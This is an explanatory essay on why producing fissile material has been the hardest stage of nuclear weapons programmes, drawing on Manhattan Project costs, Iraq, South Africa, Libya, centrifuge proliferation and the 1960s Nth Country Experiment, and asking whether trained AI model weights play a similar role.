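# Fissile material as the hardest part of making nuclear weapons, and whether trained AI models play the same role

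## What does it mean to call fissile material the long pole of a weapons programme?

Fissile material can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, in which an atomic nucleus absorbs a neutron, splits, and releases energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Fissile material* lists uranium-233, uranium-235 and plutonium-239 as the three main kinds. Weapons programmes have relied mainly on plutonium and on uranium-235 in the form of highly enriched uranium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, in *About IPFM*, calls these two materials "the key ingredients in nuclear weapons".

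Nuclear nonproliferation, the effort to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, rests largely on the claim that producing these two materials is far harder than designing a bomb around them. People who run large projects call such a task the long pole, from "the long pole in the tent", meaning the task that decides how long the whole project takes. Strictly, the phrase is about time, though people who apply it to fissile material often have cost or controllability in mind as well.

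### Material, weapon, delivery

Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction; almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5 percent uranium-235 and weapons uranium about 90 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Specialists call uranium highly enriched if it contains 20 percent or more. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by a very small difference in mass. Every method known in the early 1990s needed complex and expensive facilities, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a background study for the US Congress.

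Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor, where neutrons turn part of the uranium-238 into plutonium-239. A chemical plant then separates the plutonium from the leftover uranium and the radioactive by-products, a step called reprocessing. This route needs no enriched uranium, so a state can follow it without building an enrichment plant.

Producing fissile material is one of three stages in a weapons programme. A state must also build a weapon around the material and fit the weapon to an aircraft or missile. The Office of Technology Assessment described producing the material as "the first, and most difficult" stage. Michael McConnell, then US Director of National Intelligence, divided the work into nearly the same three parts in 2008, in Senate committee testimony quoted by Voice of America. He also thought producing the material was the most difficult part.

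Weaponization is all the work needed to turn fissile material into a usable weapon, and design is only part of it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Going Nuclear* (2001), an extract from a guide to proliferation, describes the blueprint of an early atomic bomb as within the reach of most states and getting the fissile material as the "major technical barrier". Making the non-nuclear components is harder than designing a bomb but easier than producing the material. Iraq worked on those components for several years and had not succeeded by the 1991 Gulf War.

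The difficulty of delivery depends on the kind of delivery system a state wants. The states seeking nuclear weapons in 1993 all had combat aircraft already, but making a warhead suitable for a missile could require considerably more research and development. These rankings compare tasks in general, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned that in a particular country, the government's ability to manage a long and secret technical project may matter more than any technical hurdle.

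### Critical path and slack

To find the long pole, a planner works out which tasks can run at the same time and which must wait for others. The longest chain of dependent tasks is called the critical path, and its length is the shortest time in which the project can finish. According to GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, a scheduling guide from the US Congress's audit office, tasks on the critical path generally have the least slack, meaning they can slip the least without delaying the whole project. Engineers at the chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand developed the method in the late 1950s. DuPont had used forerunners of it in the early 1940s, and these helped the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

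Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state needs 6 years to produce its material. All the other parts of the weapon take 4 years, and a separate team can work on them in parallel. Assembly takes half a year and cannot begin until both branches are complete. Write M for the material, W for the other parts and A for assembly:

total time = max(M, W) + A = max(6, 4) + 0.5 = 6.5 years

Only the longer of the two branches counts towards the total time. The fissile material takes 6 years and the other parts take 4, so the other parts have 2 years of slack.

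| Change to the plan | Material (years) | Other parts (years) | Assembly (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Other parts take 1 year longer | 6 | 5 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Other parts take 3 years longer | 6 | 7 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Material takes 1 year longer | 7 | 4 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Material arrives free on the first day | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

If the programme were given the material, it would skip six years of work but finish only two years sooner, because the other parts would still take four years and would become the new long pole. If it has to make the material itself, the other parts have two years of slack, so delaying them by one year doesn't change the finish date, and delaying them by three years pushes it back by one.

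This reasoning holds only if the two branches run in parallel. If work on the other parts couldn't start until the material was ready, the times would add up to 10.5 years, and having the material from the start would save all six years spent producing it. Real programmes fall somewhere between these cases because some of the work on the weapon has to wait for the material. Operations researchers have published a project model that tracks such dependencies task by task.

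US estimates for Iran follow the same arithmetic. Limits on enrichment under the 2015 nuclear deal kept Iran's "breakout" time, the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, at a year or more. US intelligence agencies thought the remaining steps towards a weapon would also take a year. They assumed Iran could do both at once, so the Congressional Research Service gives the total as about one year rather than two. Because both would take about a year, almost any delay to either would have delayed the weapon.

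Iran then expanded its enrichment programme from 2019. By March 2022 a State Department official put breakout at as little as one week, while the department's estimate for weaponization, a month later, was still about a year. The time needed to produce the material had fallen roughly fifty-fold, but the total time to a weapon had barely changed because weaponization was now the long pole. Others thought weaponization would be faster. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of "several months" in 2023, and the Arms Control Association judged that Iran could likely have built warheads within six months. Even these estimates are many times longer than a week. All of the figures describe Iran before the US and Israeli air strikes of June 2025, and it is unclear how fast Iran could build a weapon now.

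Which task is the long pole depends on when you start measuring. The one-week figure runs from a decision to make weapons-grade uranium, with the plants already built and a large stock of partly enriched uranium in store. The country had been building enrichment plants since the early 2000s. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) recounts that Iran halted its covert weapons programme in 2003 and afterwards worked mainly on enrichment. Counted from the start of construction, work on the material ran for some two decades, although diplomacy held it back for part of that time.

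### Three meanings of "hardest"

Calling fissile material the hardest part of a weapons programme may mean that it costs the most, takes the longest, or is the easiest for outsiders to detect and block. Each claim needs its own evidence. Accounts of the Manhattan Project provide evidence about cost but little about time. The Office of Technology Assessment drew part of this distinction in 1993, when it set out to identify the steps that are "the most difficult, time-consuming, or expensive" and, separately, the steps most open to outside control.

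The most expensive part of a weapons programme, the slowest part and the hardest part to obtain can all be different. A government in a hurry may spend more to build several plants at once, and so have the most expensive item in its budget ready early. A small team stuck on one technical problem can delay the whole programme for years at little expense. An input can also be cheap and quick to use for anyone who has it, yet nearly impossible to get because the few suppliers refuse to sell.

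Fissile material is to a large degree what economists would call excludable, meaning that others can keep a would-be user from obtaining it. Apart from a nuclear test, its production is "the most difficult and the most visible" part of making nuclear weapons, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, and international controls have concentrated on it for that reason. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards to ensure that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Each state remains responsible for protecting the material from thieves, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* explains. Supplier countries have also coordinated export restrictions since 1975, and together all these controls have made it very difficult to buy a complete plant for producing weapons material.

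This excludability depends partly on physics, since large plants are hard to build and hide, and partly on suppliers sticking to their agreement. The Office wrote that a state that managed to import weapons-usable material would "leapfrog the bulk of the international technical controls". The controls also have gaps, and by 1993 the Office already considered secret domestic production a greater danger than diversion from inspected plants.

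Weapon design is much harder to keep from others. Its basic principles have been common knowledge for decades and "cannot be controlled", in the Office's view, and a dedicated research programme can work out the engineering details. Outsiders can still try to stop experienced weapon designers from helping a newcomer. The Office thought such designers could speed up a programme significantly, mainly by steering it away from designs that would not work. Part of what they bring is tacit knowledge, which is skill learned through practice and personal contact that written documents do not convey.

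The talks with Iran show that the stage that is easiest to observe need not be the slowest. By 2015 the estimates for material and weaponization were about a year each, yet the negotiators bargained over breakout time, which measures only the material stage. A State Department official later described breakout to the Congressional Research Service as "a useful metric to help quantify" US negotiating goals. Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but they have no comparable way to measure how close engineers are to a working design. Even for material, the metric covered only the plants that Iran had declared, and US officials thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones.

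### Weights as the material, scaffolding as the design

The comparison with artificial intelligence needs a few terms. A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, nowadays usually after learning from data how to do so. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Training is the learning process, and it produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and determine how it responds. Anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file. Training begins with pretraining, a broad first pass over large amounts of data, and post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and they put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds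 of millions of dollars. Running the trained model is called inference, and it needs chips and power each time. Some developers keep their weights private, while a model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model.

A model by itself only produces output, such as text. The scaffold, or harness, is the ordinary software that connects the model to other programs, such as a calculator or web browser, carries out its commands and returns the results. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting, seeing the result and acting again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) identifies this ability to act as the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI. A tool answers or computes on request and leaves the acting to people. Given some unpaid invoices, a tool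 might list the ones that are due for a person to pay, while an agent would open the accounting program and make the payments.

In the proposed comparison, the weights of a trained frontier model correspond to fissile material, and the scaffold corresponds to the weapon's design. (Other writers have compared chips or computing power to fissile material instead.) The comparison passes all three tests if training a frontier model costs far more than writing a scaffold, takes far longer, and is easier for outsiders to detect and block. Some of these could be true and others false. If all three are true, anyone who has the weights can turn a tool into an agent with cheap software that many people know how to write, and that step would be hard to control under a law that permitted tools but restricted agents.

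But the comparison has no counterpart for the labour of making a weapon's components and getting them to work. Design is the easy part of weaponization, and in the invented example that labour would take up most of the four years on the second branch. If turning a model into a dependable agent takes a lot of similar work, the holder of the weights could still be a long way from a working agent, even though the scaffold may well be as easy as a blueprint.

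## How much harder is making fissile material than designing a weapon?

Manhattan Project spending is the usual evidence that making fissile material costs far more than designing a weapon. By the end of 1945 the project had spent about $1.89 billion, or about $30 billion in 2012 prices. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks this total down by site. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, accounted for 63 percent. Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, accounted for 21 percent, and Los Alamos, the design laboratory in New Mexico, accounted for 4 percent.

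| Item | Spending to end of 1945 ($ millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% |
| Raw and special materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together cost 21 times as much as Los Alamos. If anything, this ratio understates how much more it cost to make fissile material than to design a weapon, because Los Alamos also built the bombs.

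### What the wartime accounts measure

About 73 percent of the total was "plant" spending, which Wellerstein takes to mean construction and large one-off purchases, and the rest went to day-to-day operations. The United States was paying for an industry that could keep producing bombs, and nobody tracked the cost of a single bomb. The gap is smaller for operating costs alone, which were about $356 million at Oak Ridge and Hanford and $37 million at Los Alamos, a ratio of roughly ten to one.

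The gap was wider because the Manhattan Project was rushed. Nobody had produced enriched uranium or plutonium in quantity before, so the project built three enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, each using a different method, and the plutonium works at Hanford. It also paid for heavy water plants in case the Hanford reactors had problems, but used very little of the heavy water they made.

A state that pursued only one route to fissile material would have spent much less. If the United States had built only Hanford, which supplied the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb, the material would have cost $390 million, a little over five times the $74 million spent on Los Alamos. This ratio is a low estimate, because the $390 million leaves out raw materials and the pilot work on plutonium at Oak Ridge, while the $74 million covers work on two bomb designs.

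The accounts don't include the aircraft that carried the bombs. A reply under Wellerstein's post gives the cost of the whole B-29 bomber fleet as about $2.5 billion, more than the bomb project cost, though most of those aircraft had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Dollars are also a poor measure of scarce talent. A leading physicist's salary is tiny compared with the cost of a factory, but some countries might find it harder to get the physicist than the factory.

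Germany's failure suggests that industrial capacity was still harder to supply than scientific understanding. Wellerstein thinks German scientists were not too far behind in their understanding, but Germany never came close to an industrial production programme. He also thinks secrecy has distorted the popular picture. The physics of the bomb was the easiest part to declassify, so official accounts focused on it and left out most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering behind the production plants.

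### Iraq, South Africa and Libya

Later programmes are a better guide to what a newcomer faces, because they could start from methods that the Americans had already shown to work. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment ranked material production as the most difficult stage, and thought that making the material in dedicated plants would probably cost "many times" as much as designing and building the rest of the weapon. Producing the material at home would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars. A full-scale programme, especially a secret one, could cost 10 to 50 times as much as one that aimed at only a bomb or two and worked largely in the open or with foreign help.

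Iraq's programme was at the expensive end of that range. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq spent many billions of dollars on it, over 20 times the cost of a minimal programme, and like the Manhattan Project it funded several enrichment methods at once. The Office of Technology Assessment did not say how much of this went to material and how much to the weapon. According to *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons* (2025), a study of ten states by Grape, Branger and colleagues, Iraq's main enrichment effort used a lot of resources and progressed slowly. In 1990 Iraq was still short of enriched uranium, and its leadership ordered scientists to take some from research fuel that was under international inspection. But Iraq had also failed to finish the weapon's other components, so its case doesn't show that those were easy.

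South Africa secretly built a small arsenal in the 1980s, gave it up, and later let officials talk about it. The weapons work needed few people. Three engineers did the early research in the 1970s, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. In the early 1980s the weapons site near Pretoria employed about 100 people, of whom some 40 worked directly on weapons and only 20 built them. By 1989 the staff had grown to 300, about half of them in weapons work.

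The enrichment plant's staff was not much larger than the weapons site's. The plant ran around the clock with 250 people, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. The weapons site employed 100 people in the early 1980s and 300 in 1989. The plant's figure leaves out the people who had spent years developing the process and building the plant. Horton's *Out of (South) Africa* (1999) gives 1,000 people for the programme's whole life and at most 300 at any one time. That maximum is no more than the weapons site alone employed in 1989, so Horton's count probably excludes the enrichment plant.

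Money gives a clearer answer, but only a rough one. Waldo Stumpf, who headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, put the total cost of the programme at about 680 million rand. Other sources cited by Horton put it nearer 7 billion, on the strength of the corporation's whole budget, which also paid for civilian work. Neither total comes with a split. The weapons site had a yearly budget of about 10 million rand in the early 1980s and 20 to 25 million by the end, and the government spent another 36 million on new buildings and improvements there. The site operated from 1981 to 1989, so the sum is easy to bound:

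lowest: 9 × 10 + 36 = 126 million rand

highest: 9 × 25 + 36 = 261 million rand

That is 19 to 38 percent of Stumpf's total. If most of the remainder went on enriched uranium, the material cost roughly 1.5 to 4.5 times as much as the weapons. This estimate is weak evidence because it mixes the money of different years and omits weapons work before 1981. Still, like the American accounts, it suggests that the material cost more than the weapons, though the gap is much smaller. The weapons site's share of the 7 billion rand total would be only 2 to 4 percent, close to that of Los Alamos, but much of that total probably had nothing to do with bombs.

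Libya had design documents for a nuclear weapon but not the fissile material to build one. It bought the documents and enrichment technology from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had stolen information from the Netherlands about gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Libya had still not produced any highly enriched uranium in 2003, when Britain and the United States persuaded Muammar Gaddafi to give up the programme. Most of the equipment then went to the United States, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*.

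So a state could buy a design on paper more easily than the ability to make fissile material, even from a supplier willing to sell both. Libya's leaders chose to end the program before it had shown whether it could turn the documents into a weapon, and nobody knows whether more time would have solved its enrichment problems.

### Have centrifuges removed the barrier?

The American and South African plants, and most of Iraq's effort, used enrichment methods that were large, inefficient or both. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly all states can now build gas centrifuges instead, without foreign help or materials that exporters could withhold. The basic machine dates from the 1960s and has hardly needed to change since, while the engineering skill of ordinary states has kept rising.

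*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build an enrichment plant able to supply material for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. South Africa's weapons site cost $5.9 to $7.4 million a year to run near the end of its operation, at 1994 exchange rates. Ignoring inflation, about three years of that budget would have paid for the plant. If Kemp is right, fissile material no longer has to cost many times as much as the weapon.

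However, this figure is a minimum and covers only the plant. A state also has to pay for uranium in the right form and for the research to get the machines working, including failed attempts. The Office of Technology Assessment's minimum of hundreds of millions of dollars was at least ten times higher, and Iraq's experience shows that a real programme can cost far more than any minimum.

Kemp's evidence is mostly historical. He told MIT News in *3 Questions* that he had studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, and had concluded that the technological barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that, by his count, fourteen countries got centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Once-secret government studies point in the same direction. National Security Archive's *Early Atomic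 Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation Risk* (2012) describes an American contractor's report from about half a century earlier, which judged that a small secret plant would "not be too difficult" to build, though officials at the time added that the builders would have to solve complex technical problems.

Kemp concludes from this that controls on technology can't work forever and that governments should address the reasons states want nuclear weapons, such as fear of a neighbour or a wish for status. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, takes the argument seriously but doubts that one article will settle it, because American specialists have disagreed about supply and demand since 1945.

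Building centrifuges doesn't prove that a country can produce a bomb's worth of material in secret. Several of the countries on Kemp's list, including Italy and Sweden, never built weapons. Kemp thinks they chose not to because they valued good relations with countries such as the United States more. That is plausible, but it means their programmes were never tested on producing enough material for a bomb in secret.

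Most states that turned to centrifuges while pursuing weapons had help. Grape and colleagues find that Pakistan, North Korea and Iran all moved from plutonium towards uranium after they obtained centrifuge technology through Khan, and they call his assistance crucial to Iran's rapid progress. This doesn't refute Kemp, since a state may buy what it could have made, but it leaves his claim about unaided programmes resting largely on countries that stopped early.

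Kemp concedes that knowing how to run a research and development programme is still hard. He thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed at this because of their own politics and bureaucracy, and that technical obstacles can make such weaknesses worse. If he is right, Libya's failure had more to do with how the country ran its programme than with how hard centrifuges are to make. Export controls would also still be useful, because a badly run programme that can't buy a part may never manage to make one.

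Those controls had mixed results. Horton repeats Frank Pabian's assessment that they slowed South Africa's production and work on advanced designs by making supplies irregular, but they didn't stop the programme. In Iraq they made modern equipment hard to import, and Iraq fell back on older equipment. Pakistan responded by turning to illicit suppliers, according to Grape and colleagues, so restriction there helped create the trade that later supplied Libya.

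Kemp's argument is also more about whether outsiders can stop a state from making material than about which part is harder. The rise in industrial skill that made centrifuges easier to build must have helped weapon engineers too. Grape and colleagues, writing eleven years after Kemp, still call material production the most challenging part of a weapons programme. The old finding on cost is secure for the large plants of the 1940s and probably right for South Africa. The difference in cost could be slight for a small centrifuge plant run by competent people, but nobody has published the accounts of a weapons programme that would settle the question.

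### How visible is production?

The Office of Technology Assessment judged that plants making fissile material give outsiders their best chance of discovering a secret weapons programme. Work on the other components leaves far fewer signs. South Africa's government, for example, announced its enrichment plant in 1970 because too many people already knew about the project, and presented it as a commercial venture. Foreign governments widely suspected its real purpose. But the building for weapons work, which stood inside a vehicle-testing ground behind a turning marked only "Workshop", stayed secret for years.

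A Soviet satellite found South Africa's desert test site in 1977, and foreign pressure then stopped the planned test. Outsiders learned much less from seeing the enrichment plant. The Institute for Science and International Security points out that they didn't know when it began making highly enriched uranium or how much it had made. Other countries can therefore be alarmed by a plant they can see without knowing how close the state is to a bomb.

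Some ways of producing fissile material are easier to hide than others. Reactors are hard to hide because satellites can detect their buildings and waste heat, whereas enrichment plants can be compact and emit little. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1993 that small plants using advanced centrifuges would be particularly difficult to detect from a distance. Kemp calls detecting a secret centrifuge programme "enormously difficult".

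Grape and colleagues conclude that governments and inspectors have nonetheless had few complete surprises, because suspicion usually came well before disclosure. Purchases of specialised parts leave a trail, and people talk. A dissident group revealed two unknown Iranian sites in 2002. Iraq fits this pattern only partly. It was plainly trying to enrich uranium, but inspectors missed its largest enrichment effort until after the 1991 war. The record is also biased, since it can't include a programme that nobody ever discovered.

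Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe a race between tools that help a state hide a weapons programme and tools that help others find it. 3D printing and computer-controlled machining may let a state make parts it would otherwise have to import, and AI models may supply some of the expertise it lacks. Meanwhile, satellites carry better sensors, and AI can search images and trade records for suspicious patterns. Allison and Herzog think detection is ahead for now, but they expect it to improve in bursts, usually after a crisis exposes a failure, while commercial technology improves continuously.

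They turn this into a simple model. P is a score for the ability to evade detection, D is a score for the ability to detect, and the balance between them is P − D. They start P at 20 and D at 50, so the balance begins at −30, in the detectors' favour. P then grows quickly and levels off below a ceiling of 120, because even perfect design software would not remove the physical limits on making material. In the slowest of their three cases, with t in years,

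P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t))

A modest upgrade raises D to 55 by the third year. P reaches 55 after about 6.3 years, and the evaders are ahead from then on.

Allison and Herzog also assume one secret attempt every twenty years worldwide, rising to as many as four times that rate if evasion gets far ahead of detection. If R is the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−R). In the case with the slowest growth in evasion, R is 0.17 and the chance is 16 percent. In a second set of runs, the detectors get three large upgrades within six years.

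| Early doubling time of evasion tools | Chance of an undetected attempt in ten years, modest upgrades | With large, early upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog use these numbers to structure the problem, not to make predictions, which is sensible because the inputs are largely judgement. The seven-month figure comes from the pace at which some AI capabilities were doubling in 2025. Applying it to concealment assumes that a state gets better at hiding a plant as fast as software gets better at its tasks, but a plant still needs a building, workers and uranium. Small changes to the inputs also matter, since raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent roughly halves the expected number of undetected attempts in the fastest cases.

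The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, whose objection Allison and Herzog also report, doubts that states will easily work new technologies into their nuclear programmes, because complicated equipment and weak institutions slowed earlier attempts. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI spreads through ordinary commerce, so most states will already have people who know how to use it. This reply addresses the need for skilled users better than it addresses weak institutions, which Kemp also blamed in Libya's case.

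Weapon work is still harder to see than material production, even though a small centrifuge plant may be hard to find, because engineers can do weapon work in small or scattered laboratories, as Allison and Herzog point out. In their fastest case, even large upgrades leave a better-than-even chance of missing an attempt. They see more promise there in export controls, limits on access to model weights, and giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb, a policy Kemp had already arrived at by considering the centrifuge.

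## What did the Nth Country Experiment show?

Wartime spending at Los Alamos is a poor guide to how little effort it can take to design a bomb. In 1964 an American weapons laboratory tried to find out by asking a few young physicists who had never worked on weapons to design an atomic bomb from public sources. They didn't have to do any other part of a weapons programme. The design took them just under three years, working mostly part-time. Writers have since cited the result as proof that bomb design is easy, but the public evidence that the physicists' design would have worked is weaker than most accounts suggest.

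### An unknown number of nuclear states

In the late 1950s, American intelligence analysts wondered which country would follow the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain as the fourth nuclear power. After France tested a bomb in early 1960, they began to speak of the "Nth country problem", with N standing for however many states might come next. In March 1963, President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified government records, describes these concerns as the background to the experiment, but adds that historians still have much to learn about why the laboratory's managers approved it.

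The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed warheads for the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, ran the experiment. Some popular accounts credit the military instead. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) says Pentagon officials launched the project, and Burr's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (2003) corrects a newspaper article that called it an Army project.

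Frank (1967) wrote in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* that a country that wants a small stockpile faces two major technical problems: making the fissile material and designing the weapon. James Frank, a veteran Livermore weapon designer, coordinated the technical side of the experiment and edited its reports. The experiment addressed only the design problem.

### Three physicists

Livermore picked David Dobson and David Pipkorn in May 1964. Both were postdoctoral researchers at the laboratory who had just earned doctorates in physics, Dobson at Berkeley and Pipkorn at the University of Illinois. They agreed to spend half their time designing the bomb and the rest on ordinary research. Robert Selden, an Army officer with a new doctorate from Wisconsin, joined them in March 1965 and worked on the design full time. Pipkorn left the team in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory,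 so Dobson and Selden finished the design.

None of the three had worked on anything close to weapons. Dobson had studied radioactive decay, Pipkorn the physics of solids and Selden liquid helium. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, though he had once seen an exhibit that modelled a chain reaction with mousetraps and ping-pong balls. Selden had taken one semester of experimental nuclear physics from a Los Alamos veteran, who spent part of an hour telling stories about the place. When Livermore interviewed Selden, he tried hard to mention all the nuclear physics he knew, and was puzzled that the interviewer didn't mind how little it was.

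The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' summary of *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) describes the three as having "no nuclear knowledge", which goes too far. They understood in outline what fission was and what a bomb had to achieve, and they had the training to learn the rest by reading.

They were also better than average physicists. At a later briefing, someone asked whether any three physicists could have done the job, and Frank suggested not. He said the laboratory was strict about hiring, especially for postdoctoral researchers, who had to prove they could do independent research. He placed the three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. A small country in the 1960s might have had few physicists that good, and might have needed them for other work.

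Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden compared themselves with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, which had far more people and experience, some of the world's best physicists, and the motivation of the war. The three had twenty years of published research and knew from the start that a bomb could be built. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had told Congress in 1945 that the big secret was "that the thing went off", and Burr points out that every country that has sought nuclear weapons since then has known it.

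### The rules

Livermore wrote the ground rules in April 1964. The physicists had to produce a "credible" design with a "militarily significant" yield (the energy a bomb releases). Livermore gave them no figure for the yield, only the standard that a few such weapons should have a significant effect on a small nation's foreign relations.

The physicists could read anything public. If they wanted a calculation, an experiment or a literature search, they sent a written request to a committee of laboratory staff, stating exactly what they needed. The committee stood in for the technical departments that a real country would have, and it could use only methods from the open literature. Some of the tests were never run; the physicists described them, and the laboratory supplied the results.

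The committee never spoke to the participants about the substance of their work. To prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions", Livermore kept them apart from the weapon designers and allowed them a single contact, according to Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*. The committee also volunteered nothing. Frank compared it to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving away from it.

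American law treats any information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, whatever its sources. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden therefore needed security clearances even though their work used no classified information, and they had to do it inside a secure laboratory where many people already knew how to design nuclear weapons.

This was an obvious weakness, and Dobson and Selden kept a log of possible leaks. In July 1966 Selden heard a colleague next door drawing on a blackboard, caught the word "detonation" and left. The colleague later told him that staying to listen would probably have disqualified him. The two men went to the laboratory's open days and to a family lecture on its weapons, and reported that they had learned nothing useful. An encounter outside the laboratory left Selden more confident that he could be a "successful impostor as a bomb designer",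 but the Energy Department has blacked out most of the account. If hints did reach them, a real government with spies could expect at least as many, and Dobson and Selden thought that such a country would find out far more about Livermore than they had.

The physicists were to assume "that any material may be fabricated in any shape", and this rule matters more than the others for judging what the experiment showed. Livermore said the rule was meant to keep fabrication and procurement out of the experiment.

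### Three person-years

The laboratory planned for the experiment to take one year. The team had a first complete design by December 1965 and a final one in 1966, and submitted its full report in December 1966. Frank puts the total effort at three person-years. The designers' breakdown, which counts the period up to December 1965 as a year and a half, adds up to almost the same figure.

| Physicist | May 1964 to December 1965 | 1966 | Person-years |
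|---|---|---|---|
| Dobson | quarter time | half time | 0.9 |
| Pipkorn | half time | none | 0.75 |
| Selden | full time for the last half-year | full time | 1.5 |
| Total | | | about 3.1 |

Frank later said that almost half of the three person-years went on the final report and other documents. The designers estimated that the main report took about half a person-year, but warned against subtracting all of it because writing the report had clarified their thinking. Depending on whose figure is right, the design itself took about 1.5 to 2.5 person-years.

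A state in a hurry might have designed a bomb faster than the team did, because the team chose a plutonium bomb, which is harder to design than a uranium one. An imaginary treasury department had told them that their country could afford only one of the two materials. They thought plutonium had better long-term prospects, and they admitted that it was also a "more sophisticated, challenging, and hence appealing problem". They wrote that they could have finished a uranium design much sooner. In an official critique, two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, also noted that a government might care less about an appealing problem and more about quick results.

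The team also repeatedly underestimated how long the work would take. In late 1965 they thought they could submit a final design within a month or two. They later wrote that if they had known how much longer they would need, they would have submitted the design they already had.

The rules also slowed them down, because they spent many hours wording their requests and trying to interpret the replies. Early on, they put off some questions because they didn't want to look foolish to the senior staff who answered them. Frank thought they had missed something vital by never having to explain and defend their ideas to a wider group of equally talented colleagues.

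Other features of the experiment made the job easier than it would be for a real newcomer. The three person-years cover only the three designers, and nobody has published the hours that the committee and its helpers put in. The helpers were experts at one of the world's leading weapons laboratories, so the team could rely on the calculations it requested. A new nuclear state's support staff would also be learning and would sometimes make mistakes. The team also had calculations run on Livermore's computers, but that is no longer an advantage because any modern desktop is far more powerful, as the historian Alex Wellerstein observed in Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes*.

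So the estimate of three person-years could be considerably too high or too low. Even if a real country needed ten times as much work, ten people could do it in three years.

### Would the bomb have worked?

On 10 April 1967 the laboratory tested the design on paper and formally ended the experiment. The committee gave a party with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club". Dobson and Selden then gave a secret briefing, in the style of the television newsreaders Huntley and Brinkley, to the Central Intelligence Agency, the State Department, the Los Alamos laboratory and others.

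Officials who saw the briefing took the experiment as a success. In a 1967 State Department memo, *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, Robert Fulton told a colleague that three physicists working part-time had achieved a "workable nuclear weapons design" and that this had fairly serious implications for arms control. Fulton was passing on what he had heard at an earlier briefing, not judging the physics himself.

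The best-known verdict comes from Dobson, who told a journalist decades later that Frank had taken them aside after their last briefing at Livermore and said the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of "the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, the energy of 15,000 tons of TNT. If "the same order of magnitude" is read loosely, as within a factor of ten, it covers anything from 1.5 to 150 kilotons. Wellerstein thinks the people who wrote the experiment's rules took "militarily significant" to mean about a dozen kilotons. A two-kiloton bomb would therefore fit Dobson's recollection but fall well short of the target.

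Dobson's story is also hard to reconcile with the documents. He said they didn't learn whether the design would work until after that last briefing, in 1968. But Dobson and colleagues wrote that the laboratory had given them the results of the imaginary test in April 1967. These accounts can both be true if the results were only instrument readings and Frank's verdict came later. Nobody outside the government can tell without the censored pages.

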